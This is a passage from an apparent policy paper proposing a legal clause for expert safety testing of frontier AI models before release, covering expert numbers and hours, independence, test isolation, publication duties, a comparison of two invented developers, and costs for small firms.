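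> 2. For each hazard, at least five domain experts shall each work for at least 40 hours, within a test period of at least 20 business days. A domain expert has a relevant doctorate, three years' relevant work or equivalent experience that the developer documents. Other people may join the team.
> 3. At least two of these experts shall work for an organisation that has no financial interest in the developer, receives no payment that depends on the result and may publish its conclusions.
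> 4. The experts shall test the version with the fewest safeguards and the version planned for release. The developer shall report how often each version refused.
> 5. Before the test, the developer shall write down the scenarios, briefing, scoring, computing budget and baseline, and the result that would prevent release. It shall justify these choices and give the experts time to depart from the scenarios.
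> 6. If the model can act on computers during the test, someone who didn't build the test environment shall check its isolation first. A person shall monitor the test and be able to stop it.
> 7. The developer shall keep complete records for ten years. At release it shall publish the number, fields and hours of the experts, the versions they tested, an outline of its method, its main findings and a reason for anything it withholds.
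> 8. A developer may replace the numbers in paragraph 2 if it shows the regulator before release that experts would find at least as much using another method. Compliance with this clause doesn't prove that a test was state of the art.

Five experts working 40 hours each would spend 200 hours on each hazard. Anthropic estimated in 2023 that each field would need 100 hours or more, so this total is demanding but not excessive. Even 200 one-hour sessions without a finding would not prove that a model is safe. With the correlation of 0.3 assumed in the earlier calculation, the chance that a session reveals a danger could still be as high as about 17 per cent. Ten experts working 20 hours each would lower that limit to about 10 per cent in the same total time. But each would have half as long to learn how to question the model, and the developer would have to find twice as many experts.

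The exception in paragraph 1 is narrower than the Code's because the earlier model must itself have passed through an expert test.

### Two developers under the clause

Dogwood and Elm are two invented companies. Dogwood asks three generalists on its staff, all good programmers, to attack its new model for two days. They write a plan, test the release version in a chat window and publish everything they did. Elm brings in thirty specialists, ten per hazard, for 20 business days. Three in each group come from an independent firm. They test both versions, and a second engineer checks the isolation. Elm then publishes one sentence announcing that experts found no unacceptable risk.

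| Requirement | Dogwood | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | Fails: none for any hazard | Passes: ten per hazard |
| Time | Fails: 48 hours in total, against 600 | Passes: 4,800 hours in total |
| Independence | Fails | Passes |
| Versions | Fails: release version only | Passes |
| Written plan and reasons | Has a plan, but can't justify it for weapons | Depends on its internal records |
| Publication | Passes | Fails |

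Dogwood fails even though its report is honest and complete. A stricter reporting duty wouldn't help, because the report already shows that nobody on the team could judge a dangerous answer about a virus. Dogwood would also fail under the Code, since its team lacks domain knowledge. It might pass the Illinois audit if it had promised in its framework only what it actually did.

Elm's test is far more likely to find a danger, and under the Code it might be acceptable once the AI Office had received the details. The clause adds a duty to let outsiders see enough to judge the test. If Elm wrote down its method before the test, it can publish an outline within days. Otherwise, it would have to repeat at least part of the test with scoring and limits set in advance, because staff who already know the results could choose a threshold that the model passes.

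A sensible regulator would treat the two failures differently. It would keep Dogwood's model off the market until experts had tested it. It could let Elm release its model while Elm prepared the missing account, as long as the regulator had the complete records and they showed that Elm had set its method beforehand.

### Whether the minimum would become the maximum

Elm might also conclude from the clause that it had hired too many people. It could then use five experts per hazard instead of ten in its next exercise, and nothing in the clause would prevent this. The three-year interval between nuclear evaluations shows that this concern is realistic.

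The clause reduces the problem in two ways. Paragraph 8 keeps the minimum separate from the state of the art, so a large developer could meet every number and still breach Article 55. Each company must also publish its numbers, so the public could see if Elm halved its team. California's system of approved verifiers might give companies a further reason to exceed the minimum. In an analysis of an earlier version of SB 813, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the verifiers as "super-auditors" who could assess whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance. The committee also recorded opposition from technology trade associations.

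Some careful developers would probably still cut back their testing. The minimum is still worth having because an attacker can choose which model to use. If nine companies test thoroughly and the tenth releases a dangerous model after two days of testing, the attacker will use the tenth company's model. Raising the standard of the weakest test is therefore more valuable than preserving a high average, as long as the best exercises don't get too much worse.

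### Whether small developers can pay

The clause requires 600 hours of expert work for the three hazards. At an illustrative rate of 250 dollars an hour, that work would cost 150,000 dollars. If secure access, engineering, contracts and analysis bring the total to ten times as much, a test would cost 1.5 million dollars. The main American duties begin at 500 million dollars in revenue, and companies of that size can afford a test that costs 0.3 per cent of it.

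European law could reach smaller companies because coverage depends on the model rather than on revenue. The law presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to their statement on a Future of Life Institute website. But as computing gets cheaper, more firms will cross a fixed threshold. The Code lets small and medium-sized firms shorten their reports and ask the AI Office for help finding outside evaluators. METR (2025) has also put a sample safety framework into the public domain, with sections on evaluators' qualifications and resources, so a small company doesn't have to write its own from scratch.

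It is reasonable to let small developers write shorter reports, but not to let them use fewer experts, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous if a small company made it. It would be better to share the cost of the experts. Illinois will charge large developers a proportional fee to cover the cost of administering its law. A regulator could use a similar fee to keep a panel of experts on call and lend them to small developers at a reduced price.
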